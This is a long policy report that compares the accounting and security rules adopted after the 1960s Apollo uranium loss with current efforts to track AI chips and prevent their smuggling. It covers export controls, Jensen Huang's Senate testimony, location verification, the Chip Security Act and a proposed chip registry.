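Material that the United States had not verified was therefore not necessarily missing. Officials believed that more than 10,000 kilograms of the HEU was in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan, where they considered it adequately protected. They also told the auditors that IAEA inspections gave some assurance. But the GAO pointed out that IAEA inspectors do not record which country supplied the material, and normally keep their findings confidential. American teams made 55 visits to foreign sites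 between 1994 and 2010 and found that security met international guidelines only about half the time. The United States needed permission for each visit.

The United States seldom used its right to information. Most of the agreements required the foreign partner to report its inventory on request, but the United States compared accounts every year with only five partners and exchanged figures for individual sites with only one of those five. Japan's report was 69 pages long, while the report for all 27 countries in Euratom was one page long.

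The agencies said annual comparisons of accounts with every partner were unnecessary. Department of Energy officials also argued that site-by-site reporting would be a burden, because the United States would have to provide the same detail about foreign material on its own territory. That burden was real, and comparing accounts would not have proved that the uranium was physically there. But Australia, which exported about 13 percent of the world's uranium each year, compared accounts annually with all its partners and told its parliament where its material was, even though it too lacked custody of the material.

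## The rules written after Apollo

The AEC would probably have had to replace its policy of financial liability even if no uranium had gone missing at Apollo. Once the 1964 Act let companies own the material, the AEC could no longer bill them for losing it or write accounting duties into a lease, so it would have to regulate them instead. The Apollo shortage made this more urgent. The Press' *Uranium Lost* (1966) reported in September that the loss had disturbed the AEC enough for it to begin strengthening its controls.

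### Written procedures and a yearly inventory

In May 1966 the AEC finished reviewing the 1955 policy and decided to rely more on definite accounting requirements for licensees, according to the General Accounting Office. On January 25, 1967, it approved amendments to its regulations on special nuclear material. The amendments would require certain licensees to write down their accounting procedures, follow them, submit them to the AEC, and take a physical inventory at least once a year.

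The requirements were modest, but written procedures gave inspectors something definite to check a plant against. At Apollo, the AEC's offices had disagreed about which standard to apply. The inventory rule added less, because NUMEC had already taken periodic inventories and still could not say when or where it had lost the uranium.

NUMEC's next inventory showed another limit of the rule. The AEC could require a count by a certain date, but much of the material NUMEC had to count could not be measured well. The company proposed to count its uranium on March 31, 1967, then agreed with the AEC to wait until April 30 so that it could first reduce the amount in the plant. The AEC put off its own check because about half of the uranium was in scrap residues. NUMEC went ahead with the count alone, and an AEC team arrived on May 10.

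### The Lumb panel and the new penalties

The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had also asked a panel of outside advisers to independently review the agency's safeguards, both for material used in the United States and for material sent abroad. The panel first met on August 5, 1966 (Lumb, 1967, *AEC Safeguards Committee Activities*).

The panel reported the following March that the existing safeguards were inadequate, particularly because a growing number of power reactors would produce more plutonium. It warned that a black market could develop and that criminal or terrorist groups might divert material to make bombs. The panel recommended severe criminal penalties and rewards for informers, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *A-Bomb Black Market Feared*.

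The panel was worried about thieves who might bribe or threaten an employee and would not care what the company had to pay under the policy of 1955. Rewards made sense against these thieves because a witness can report a theft too small to distinguish from measurement error. A reward might have led the witness from the Apollo loading dock to come forward while investigators could still check his story, but it would also have given other people a reason to make up stories.

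The AEC also needed a practical way to punish bad accounting. It could ask for a prosecution or take away a licence, but both were drastic responses to incomplete records. In 1969 it asked Congress for the power to fine licensees up to $5,000 per violation, with a limit of $10,000 for a continuing violation in any thirty days. Senator John Pastore proposed limits of $2,500 and $7,500. Both bills appear in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Omnibus Legislation* (1969), along with proposals to double the basic maximum sentence for diversion to ten years and to abolish the death penalty for the gravest cases. Congress added civil fines to the Atomic Energy Act.

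The AEC valued about 0.4 kilograms of U-235 at $5,000, so the fines would not have deterred anyone who wanted a bomb. They were better suited to the faults that AEC survey teams had kept finding at Apollo, such as missing labels and unrecorded transfers. For years the AEC had responded to these with letters of advice.

### Physical protection in 1964 and 1977

Rules on guarding nuclear material took longer. While the AEC still existed, GAO told Congress that the agency's security requirements and inspection practices both needed improvement. During the 1970s the AEC and then the NRC built up separate physical protection regulations, known as Part 73.

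In a 1980 case study, Altman and colleagues compared the protection at Apollo in the spring of 1964 with the protection in 1977, when Babcock & Wilcox ran the plant. They considered the changes already made much larger than the ones still needed. But an NRC evaluation in the autumn of 1977 recommended stronger safeguards, and the company stopped producing highly enriched uranium before it could put them in place.

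In 1964 one guard worked each night shift at NUMEC's Apollo plant. He carried a revolver with five rounds and no radio, and divided his time between the entrance and hourly patrols. Nine of the plant's ten uranium "vaults" were areas inside the building enclosed by chain-link fence. Guards found vaults unlocked and unattended three times between April 1963 and June 1964. The vault for highly enriched product had a ventilation opening in its outer wall, and during a government audit one person forced its screen partly open in 15 seconds without tools. Some guards knew the combination to this vault because one of the clocks that recorded their patrols was inside it, so a guard working alone at night could have let himself in.

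The plant nevertheless met the requirements of the AEC's security manual for unclassified uranium. For the largest quantities in use, the manual required conditions that would stop "unauthorized persons" from removing a significant amount unnoticed. This requirement did not cover employees authorised to handle the uranium, who had the best opportunity to take it.

The case study describes the protection measures one at a time. The last column below gives an assessment of what each could have done about the Apollo loss.

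| Measure | Apollo in spring 1964 | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Searching people as they leave | A look inside lunch buckets at some shift changes, at least once a month | Prevents or detects theft of small amounts by an employee |
| Never leaving one person alone with uranium | None | Prevents theft by one insider |
| Tamper-indicating seals | None | Shows which stored containers someone has opened |
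| Alarms | One, on an outside gate, which sounded only on the spot | Detects a break-in |
| Controls on waste for burial | Health and safety checks only | Detects uranium leaving as waste, by accident or on purpose |
| Checks on shipments | By NUMEC's own staff | Detects false contents, if outsiders do the checking |

If NUMEC lost the uranium through carelessness, searches and alarms would have made no difference. Measuring the waste would have helped most, because Zalman Shapiro's belief that the missing uranium was in the burial drums could have been tested before anyone had to dig them up.

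If one or two employees stole the uranium, searches would have been the best defence. An employee taking 100 grams at a time would have needed 670 trips to remove the 67 kilograms missing from the Astronuclear account, and even unreliable searches would probably have caught him.

If NUMEC's managers took part, most of these measures would have failed. The guards were NUMEC employees, and the security manager reported through two other executives to the company's president. A domestic shipment needed signatures from production, the vault, quality control, shipping and safety staff, so a false shipment would have had to deceive or involve several people. That is a reason to doubt that one took place, but all of those people worked for NUMEC.

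For exports, an AEC office signed the receipt itself once the foreign government reported that the uranium had arrived. Because the place of receipt was the American port of export, the transfer could be complete on paper before the uranium had left the country. Only an inspector from outside the company who opened or measured the containers could have closed this gap.

None of the measures in the table would have shown where in the process the uranium had disappeared. That required better accounts.

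### Part 74

The NRC's present accounting rules, in Part 74 of its regulations, divide plants into three tiers by how much material they hold and how useful it would be in a bomb. According to NRC guidance, the middle tier includes plants with more than 1 kilogram of U-235 in highly enriched uranium but less than a "formula quantity". A formula quantity is 5 kilograms, so Apollo would have been in the strictest tier.

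A company writes a detailed plan for meeting the rules. Once the NRC accepts the plan, it becomes a condition of the licence, and inspectors check whether the company follows it. This addresses the General Accounting Office's main complaints about how the AEC had supervised Apollo.

The guidance for plants with low-enriched uranium, the least dangerous kind, shows how much stricter the rules have become. Joy, in *Acceptable Standard Format and Content for the Fundamental Nuclear Material Control Plan* (1995), lists these requirements, among others:

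- **Item control.** The company must know the location and contents of every container, except those that workers have filled, moved or emptied in the past eight hours.
- **Physical inventory.** At intervals averaging no more than twelve months, staff must find every listed item, measure all loose material and remeasure a random sample of unsealed containers. The inventory must have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of a quantity set for that plant.
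- **Investigation.** The company must investigate any sign that 500 grams or more of U-235 is missing from containers or equipment. Smaller losses count towards the same limit, so a thief cannot avoid an investigation simply by taking 100 grams at a time.
- **Separation of duties.** The people in charge of the inventory must be independent of the people in charge of production, although they may use production data.

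These rules could have made a difference in two episodes at Apollo in 1963, when NUMEC lost track of almost 5 kilograms of U-235 in oxide it had set aside and about 2.5 kilograms of material that workers had spoiled in a furnace. Both amounts are several times the 500-gram limit. Item control would have required NUMEC to explain the discrepancies while the workers still remembered what they had done and the production records still existed.

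The strictest tier adds process monitoring, in which staff compare what enters each step with what comes out, without waiting for the next inventory. For the material easiest to use in a bomb, the tests must have a 95 percent chance of detecting the sudden loss of 5 kilograms within three working days. For less attractive material in the same tier, the limit is seven days. Each plant's plan sets a deadline for explaining an alarm, and the company must notify the NRC if it misses that deadline.

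The section on measurement and accounting in the strictest tier took effect only in January 1990, according to the NRC, although earlier regulations had covered some of the same topics. The agency had introduced a standard form for reporting inventory results in October 1986, then had to revise it, partly because the plus and minus signs were confusing.

### The national database

According to its headings, *10 CFR Part 74* also requires companies to report transfers, balances, inventory results, and any loss, theft or attempted theft. Reports on transfers and balances go into the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS), a national database that serves the NRC and the Department of Energy.

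The database succeeded the AEC's file of transfer forms. Like the paper system, it is vulnerable to collusion, and it relies on inspectors and each plant's own measurements to make up for this.

### Costs and objections

An inventory is expensive partly because a plant normally has to stop work and clean out its equipment. But the rules for low-enriched uranium allow a company to leave some or all of its equipment running if the uncertainty in its balance stays within 0.25 percent of the "active inventory", which is roughly the material that has moved through the accounts since the last count.

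NUMEC had objected that its processes changed too often for fixed controls. Part 74 partly addresses this by setting objectives and letting companies choose their methods. According to the guidance, a company could ignore most of the recommendations and still comply, though Joy thought this unlikely.

Part 74 sets a standard for how large a loss a company must be able to detect, and the NRC can test whether a plant meets it. A regulator can therefore give companies a good deal of freedom without returning to the policy of 1955.

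Official estimates of security costs mostly concern power reactors. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) calculates that relaxing the agency's security rules would save industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on how heavily future savings are discounted. But the package also covers drug testing, limits on working hours and the storage of spent fuel, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of keeping track of uranium.

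### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The accounting rules have changed very little so far, but the agency has proposed much larger changes to the rules on guarding.

Under a separate order, the NRC gave some old or little-used regulations an expiry date of January 8, 2027, which it can extend. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) discusses only one provision of Part 74, which covers who may issue binding interpretations of the rules. The duties to measure, record and report remain.

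The security proposal of June 2026 would replace many detailed requirements in Part 73 with performance standards. Part 73 covers both theft of nuclear material and sabotage, and applies to fuel plants and reactors. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" and that the new ones would focus on credible risks (NRC, 2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argued that the aim was simply to save reactor owners money and that the plan would leave plants more vulnerable to attack.

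Apollo partly supports the critics' caution. Accountants can use statistics to test a performance standard for a material balance, but it is harder to calculate whether a guard force would stop a determined thief. If the NRC removes a specific requirement, such as a search at an exit, it needs another way to check whether the replacement works.

A proposal on materials licensing, also from June, would amend several parts of the regulations but not Part 74, according to Power Magazine. A proposed rule for very small reactors may affect the accounting rules more directly, since the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists Part 74 among the parts involved. All three were still proposals on September 1, 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave January and February 2027 as the expected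 dates for the final versions.

### Government material in private plants today

The Department of Energy is again offering companies nuclear material from government stocks, including surplus plutonium and high-assay low-enriched uranium, which is between 5 and 20 percent U-235. As in the 1960s, the terms of supply determine who keeps title and who pays for losses. But a company that holds the material under an NRC licence has to follow Part 74 regardless of who owns it.

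Plants that work under the department's own authority follow its accounting rules instead. The materials proposal would change how responsibility passes between regulators for "pilot fuel lines", small plants for making new kinds of fuel. Experience at Apollo, where leased and contract uranium came under different rules, suggests that a clear handover of responsibility matters more for the accounts than who owns the material.

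## How AI chips are tracked now, and how they are smuggled

The United States has no equivalent of Part 74 for AI chips. Its export rules govern where companies may send advanced chips and, since November 2026, how some foreign data centres may use them. But no general rule requires an owner to inventory its chips or report one missing. The companies that make, assemble, sell and install the chips keep most of the records, each covering only its own part of the supply chain.

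### From the foundry to the data centre

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs them and pays other companies to make them. A foundry, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, forms the circuits on silicon wafers. A packaging plant then cuts up the wafers and joins the pieces to memory. These manufacturers have a good commercial reason to count the chips carefully, because a finished chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

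American rules also make manufacturers check what they are producing and for whom. A foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless there are accepted grounds for treating it as something else. In November 2026 the government reduced the ways to overcome this presumption for some designers it has not approved, depending on where they or their parent companies are based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foundry could count every chip correctly and still unknowingly deliver them all to a front company.

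Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the next step to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. "We sell chips to computer companies who assemble chips from our company," he said, along with chips from other suppliers (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). The computer company builds several AI chips into each server. Tracing a chip after that requires matching its serial number to the server's, and the server's to a buyer. The server maker can do this for its own customers, but a distributor further along may know only which servers it bought and sold.

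The government has less information about shipments than the companies do. An exporter shipping servers from the United States files an electronic customs declaration that gives the recipient, the value and the export classification, but normally not the chips' serial numbers. If a manufacturer builds a server in Taiwan and ships it straight to Malaysia, nobody files an American declaration, even though American licensing rules still apply to the chips inside.

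In the 1960s, the AEC could use signed transfer forms to work out how much enriched uranium each company should have. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export rules, has no such running balance for the buyers of AI chips. If a distributor in one country sells a server to a reseller in another, both may have accurate invoices that no official compares.

Chips can also become hard to track after delivery. Huang told the senators that data centres often keep servers in their boxes for weeks or months before setting them up, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). An unplugged chip cannot transmit its location, so until then someone has to open the box to check what is in it.

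### Licences, records and inspections

A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and to some other countries. On November 19, 2026, BIS extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these five as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Shipments to them do not need a licence if the seller reports them and the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

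Exports to many other countries, including most close American allies, do not normally require a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have created a worldwide licensing system with several tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The government therefore has no licence application on file for many of the chips outside the United States.

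Exporters must keep their records for five years, produce them if BIS asks, and investigate their customers. Under the new rule, chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres must check for direct or indirect ownership by anyone in an embargoed country or in Macau. This is more than the AEC asked in 1955, when it let private companies decide how to look after their uranium.

As in 1955, though, the government relies heavily on the companies' own diligence and on the threat of prison, now up to twenty years for a wilful violation. Many of the duties also depend on what a seller knows. Under export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, and prosecutors can infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts. But a seller three transactions away from the smuggler may see no warning signs.

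BIS can check a buyer's premises before it approves a licence and return later to see whether the goods are there, but it has few people for this work. In 2025 it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes four of the five countries it has since singled out for diversion risk. Its officers also need the host government's cooperation, as American teams did when they visited foreign sites that held American uranium. In the new rule, BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion, which may persuade some of them to do more checking themselves.

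### How many chips smugglers have moved

At Apollo, the AEC could calculate how much uranium was unaccounted for by taking what NUMEC had received and subtracting what it had shipped and what it still held. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI chips. Manufacturers know how many chips they sold, but nobody has a closing inventory, which would count the chips still held by the customers who were allowed to have them.

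Researchers have to estimate smuggling from indirect evidence instead, such as press reports of individual operations. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate is good evidence that smuggling was more than a marginal problem, but its range is much too wide to show whether a new rule has reduced it.

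Criminal cases provide firmer figures for smaller quantities. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people in a scheme that allegedly sent about 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China. The next month, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of the more advanced H100 and H200 chips. They had exported some of the chips, tried to export others, and falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

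In a third, much larger case, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If each chip cost $40,000 including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 chips, well above the low end of the think tank's estimate for all of 2024. But the charges are allegations, and the total value in an indictment can include goods that never reached China.

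The prosecutions are more useful for showing where the controls failed than for measuring total smuggling, since they leave out everyone who was not caught. Smugglers can use false papers to get past controls that rely on paperwork. Judging by the sums involved, they can apparently buy chips in bulk through ordinary commercial channels and do not need to steal them one at a time.

This also makes the crime different from most of the uranium thefts described earlier. Leonid Smirnov stole uranium from his employer, Luch, whose accounts could in principle have shown a shortage. A smuggler who buys a server has paid for it, so the manufacturer's and distributor's books both balance. Only the government has an interest in where the server went next, and it keeps no such accounts.

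### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia had a direct commercial stake in how people described chip smuggling. On December 3, 2026, its CEO, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, NPR reported in *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee's chairman, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

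Huang also said that Nvidia had complied with all American export controls and had never knowingly diverted its technology. He blamed the length of the supply chain, and AP quoted him as saying the chips reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer." Both statements can be true, because a company can obey the rules on its own sales and still lose track of its products after several resales.

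His written evidence was more carefully limited. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, said that, to his belief, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on, or would pass them on, to China. This covers what Nvidia believed when it made its sales, but not how hard it had looked for the facts, which matters because the law treats deliberately avoiding them as a form of knowledge. Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

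Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had inspected some of its shipments, but Huang said that Megaspeed blocked some inspections and that he came to suspect it did not want Nvidia to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department was also investigating.

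A customer can have innocent reasons for turning away a supplier's inspectors, such as protecting its clients' secrets. But the episode shows how little a seller can do after delivery. Nvidia could refuse to sell Megaspeed more chips, but Huang described no way for it to find out what had happened to those in the unopened boxes. The AEC had more power over NUMEC because it owned the uranium and could send a survey team into the plant, though it was slow to use that power.

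The case also raises doubts about leaving inspections to a company that profits from selling the chips. Huang had been in a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and, AP reported, had not told Nvidia's board or the government. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of having ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he did not believe she was a spy and that he had never given her confidential information. Whatever the investigations find, a government inspector in his position would normally have had to disclose the relationship and leave the case to someone else.

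### Using chips without moving them

A Chinese company can use AI chips outside China by renting a data centre in another country, sending its data and software over the internet, and getting a trained model back. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. This involves no smuggling if the servers arrived lawfully and stayed where they were.

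Export law developed to control shipments, and for years it mostly treated renting computing power as a service outside the licence rules. The November 2026 rule brings some of these rentals under export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

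Under the new control, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in an embargoed country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster explains that the control also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips to serve permitted customers may need a licence before it takes on Chinese customers.

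BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the trillions of operations that a chip can carry out each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s:

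**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760**

Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold is low enough to cover any serious attempt to train one at a single site. The following examples assume that a data centre in Singapore acquired its chips lawfully and has no other Chinese customers.

| Case | Where the chips are | Position under the new rule | Could a location check reveal it? |
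|---|---|---|---|
| A reseller sends servers on to China without a licence | China | Unlawful | Yes, if the chips still report |
| A Chinese company rents 500 H100s | Singapore | Below the threshold | No |
| A Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s to train a language model | Singapore | Licence required | No |
| A Chinese retailer rents 5,000 H100s to recommend products to shoppers | Singapore | Exempt | No |

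In the last three cases the chips are where they should be, so an official would have to examine the data centre's customer accounts. To tell the third case from the fourth, the official would also need to know what the customer was running. BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems because it does not consider them the same kind of security threat, but they run on the same chips.

BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its chips among connected buildings. A Chinese company might still stay below the threshold by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. This arrangement would be poorly suited to training one very large model, which needs fast links between its chips, but it would work for running many copies of a finished model.

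Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to dispute. Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide, but it also supports legislation that would give the rule explicit statutory authority. Until Congress passes such a law or a court decides the question, it will be hard to say how much remote use before November 2026 was unlawful.

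### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's main technical response to physical smuggling is Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang testified, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, as Megaspeed did. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

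Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement. The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year, and the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 alone was 140,000.

Customers who volunteer to use a tracking tool are probably not the ones who intend to smuggle, so a voluntary tool is likely to miss the chips that matter most. If every chip at a company is required to report, the company has to explain any chip that stops reporting, much as a uranium plant has to explain a numbered container missing from its inventory. The chip may only have broken or lost its connection, so someone still has to check in person. The requirement also leaves out foreign buyers that are not neoclouds, and any server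 still in its box.

Precision is less of a problem. Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than Shanghai, but not always enough to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. It also could not show which of two neighbouring companies had the chip.

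### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By November it was one of three chip-security bills that negotiators were considering for the annual defence authorisation bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Chip Security Act had support from both parties but was not yet law when Huang testified on December 3.

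The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several kinds, including inspections of the buyer's site, statements from the company, and signals that a chip exchanges with a computer in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of that computer. A slower reply is harder to interpret because the network may have caused the delay.

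How much the bill would achieve depends heavily on which of these mechanisms the department chose. If the department accepted companies' statements about where their chips are, it would repeat the AEC's arrangement with NUMEC, in which the government relied mostly on what the holder told it. Inspections and signals would give the government evidence that does not depend entirely on the holder's word.

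The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than a private conversation, because it shows that Nvidia can already verify the location of many chips whose owners cooperate. The association could reasonably reply that nobody has tested such a system against owners who are trying to defeat it.

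The association also feared that the bill would reduce American companies' exports. Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argued in a letter to congressional leaders that reliable verification would increase exports, because officials could approve them faster and open more markets to American chips. The companies develop tracking technology and acknowledged that they would benefit, Sputnik reported. Their argument is still plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where BIS now requires licences mainly because it fears that chips will be sent on elsewhere.

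A different objection is that the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic with no legal training, points out that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. A holder who knows the date could move incriminating equipment out before the inspectors arrive, or bring missing servers back for the day. Rehman also thought a year was too long to wait, given how fast AI is advancing, and urged the department to act well before the deadline.

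## What an accounting system for AI chips would look like

An inspector who finds 4,000 AI chips in a data centre cannot tell whether any are missing without knowing how many should be there. An accounting system for chips would have to supply that number from a running record, and inspectors would need a way to check it against the chips.

Most current proposals go back to two papers from 2023. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to check whether anyone had trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and developers would keep enough records of each training run to explain the snapshots. This would fail if a developer could train on chips that inspectors did not know about, so Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply chain to stop anyone from secretly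 amassing large numbers of chips.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, used nuclear inspections as a model for verifying AI treaties. AI inspectors, like nuclear ones, would have to verify national inventories of items with civilian and military uses without exposing sensitive information. Baker thought states would be less willing to accept costly checks for AI, at least while they gave AI security a fairly low priority.

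Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described something closer to an accounting system. Inspectors would check the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture until the chips were destroyed at the end of their working lives.

### Chips in place of uranium

Each part of the nuclear system has a rough equivalent for chips:

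| In a uranium plant | For AI chips | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and U-235 content | Serial number, backed by a secret key in the chip | Nobody has to measure anything, but a label is easy to copy |
| Material balance area | Data centre, or one hall of it | Installed chips seldom move |
| Ledger and transfer forms | Registry, with a notice of each sale or move | Chips pass through many more companies |
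| Physical inventory | Inspection of the racks, or a remote check | Nobody has to empty the equipment |
| Known losses | Failed, returned and destroyed chips | A broken chip is still there to inspect |
| MUF | Registered chips that nobody can produce | The registry lists the missing items one by one |

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, transfers 1,500 to another site and sends 45 for destruction. It should have 10,455. If a full count finds 10,440, the total is 15 short. In a uranium plant, a difference of 0.14 percent could easily be measurement error. A count of chips has no such error, so either someone has made a mistake in the records or 15 identifiable chips are missing.

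The inspectors should compare serial numbers as well as totals. If the data centre had sold 15 registered chips and installed 15 unregistered ones, the total would still be correct, but 15 serial numbers would not match the list. Serial numbers give this system a large advantage over the accounts at Apollo, where NUMEC could mix uranium from several contracts and no laboratory could separate it afterwards.

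Other features of chips make accounting harder. The AEC's team listed about 2,300 items at Apollo, while Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year, and many of them change hands several times. Chips are not radioactive, so a radiation detector at the door cannot find one in a bag, and they leave no traces like the uranium particles the CIA reportedly found near Dimona. People can also use chips remotely, which does not change the inventory.

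Chips become obsolete within years, whereas U-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. A chip that goes missing therefore becomes less useful over time. But companies replace and resell old chips in bulk, and someone has to record and check every transfer and disposal.

### The registry

A registry could begin at the factory and build on records the industry already keeps. Fewer than two dozen facilities in the world can make advanced AI chips, according to Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*. The manufacturer would enter each chip's identity, and later entries would add its owner, holder and location.

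Resale makes chips difficult to track. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that a few large distributors supply small resellers scattered around the world. They want BIS to run a central registry that covers re-exports from third countries as well as US exports, but they doubt that every government would cooperate.

The registry could model resales on the AEC's transfer form, with the seller remaining responsible for a chip until the buyer confirmed its arrival. A seller who didn't report a sale would still have to account for the chip. As at Apollo, two companies could still collude by confirming delivery of chips that had gone somewhere else. The registry would need evidence from a third party to catch them.

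BIS already requires a small group of data centres, those it has approved in advance as "validated end users", to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, though Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend those rules.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that a single body should know each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The paper also recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the computers that check locations, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest. Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a large customer that blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, support that advice.

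BIS would also need the staff to act on what it learned. *Report Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 election, judged a registry immediately feasible but warned that BIS was too underfunded to enforce one. The administration has since requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not close the funding gap.

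### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. A chip chosen at random has a 99 percent chance of being present. The chance that all the chips in a sample are present shrinks with each one added, and falls to 5 percent at about 300:

**0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05**

A random sample of 300 therefore has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Finding a smaller theft takes many more checks:

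| Missing from 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 460 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 25,900 | 36,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 99,000 |

How many chips inspectors must check depends mainly on the share that is missing. In a stock of 10 million, 300 checks would still probably reveal a loss of 1 percent, or 100,000 chips. For the same chance of detecting a loss of 1,000 chips, inspectors would need about 29,900 checks.

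A regulator therefore has to decide how large a loss matters, as the IAEA did with its "significant quantity". Chips have no agreed equivalent. One possible figure is the computing power at which BIS now requires a licence for remote use by Chinese companies, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Detecting that loss would take about 390 checks in a stock of 100,000 chips and about 39,300 in a stock of 10 million.

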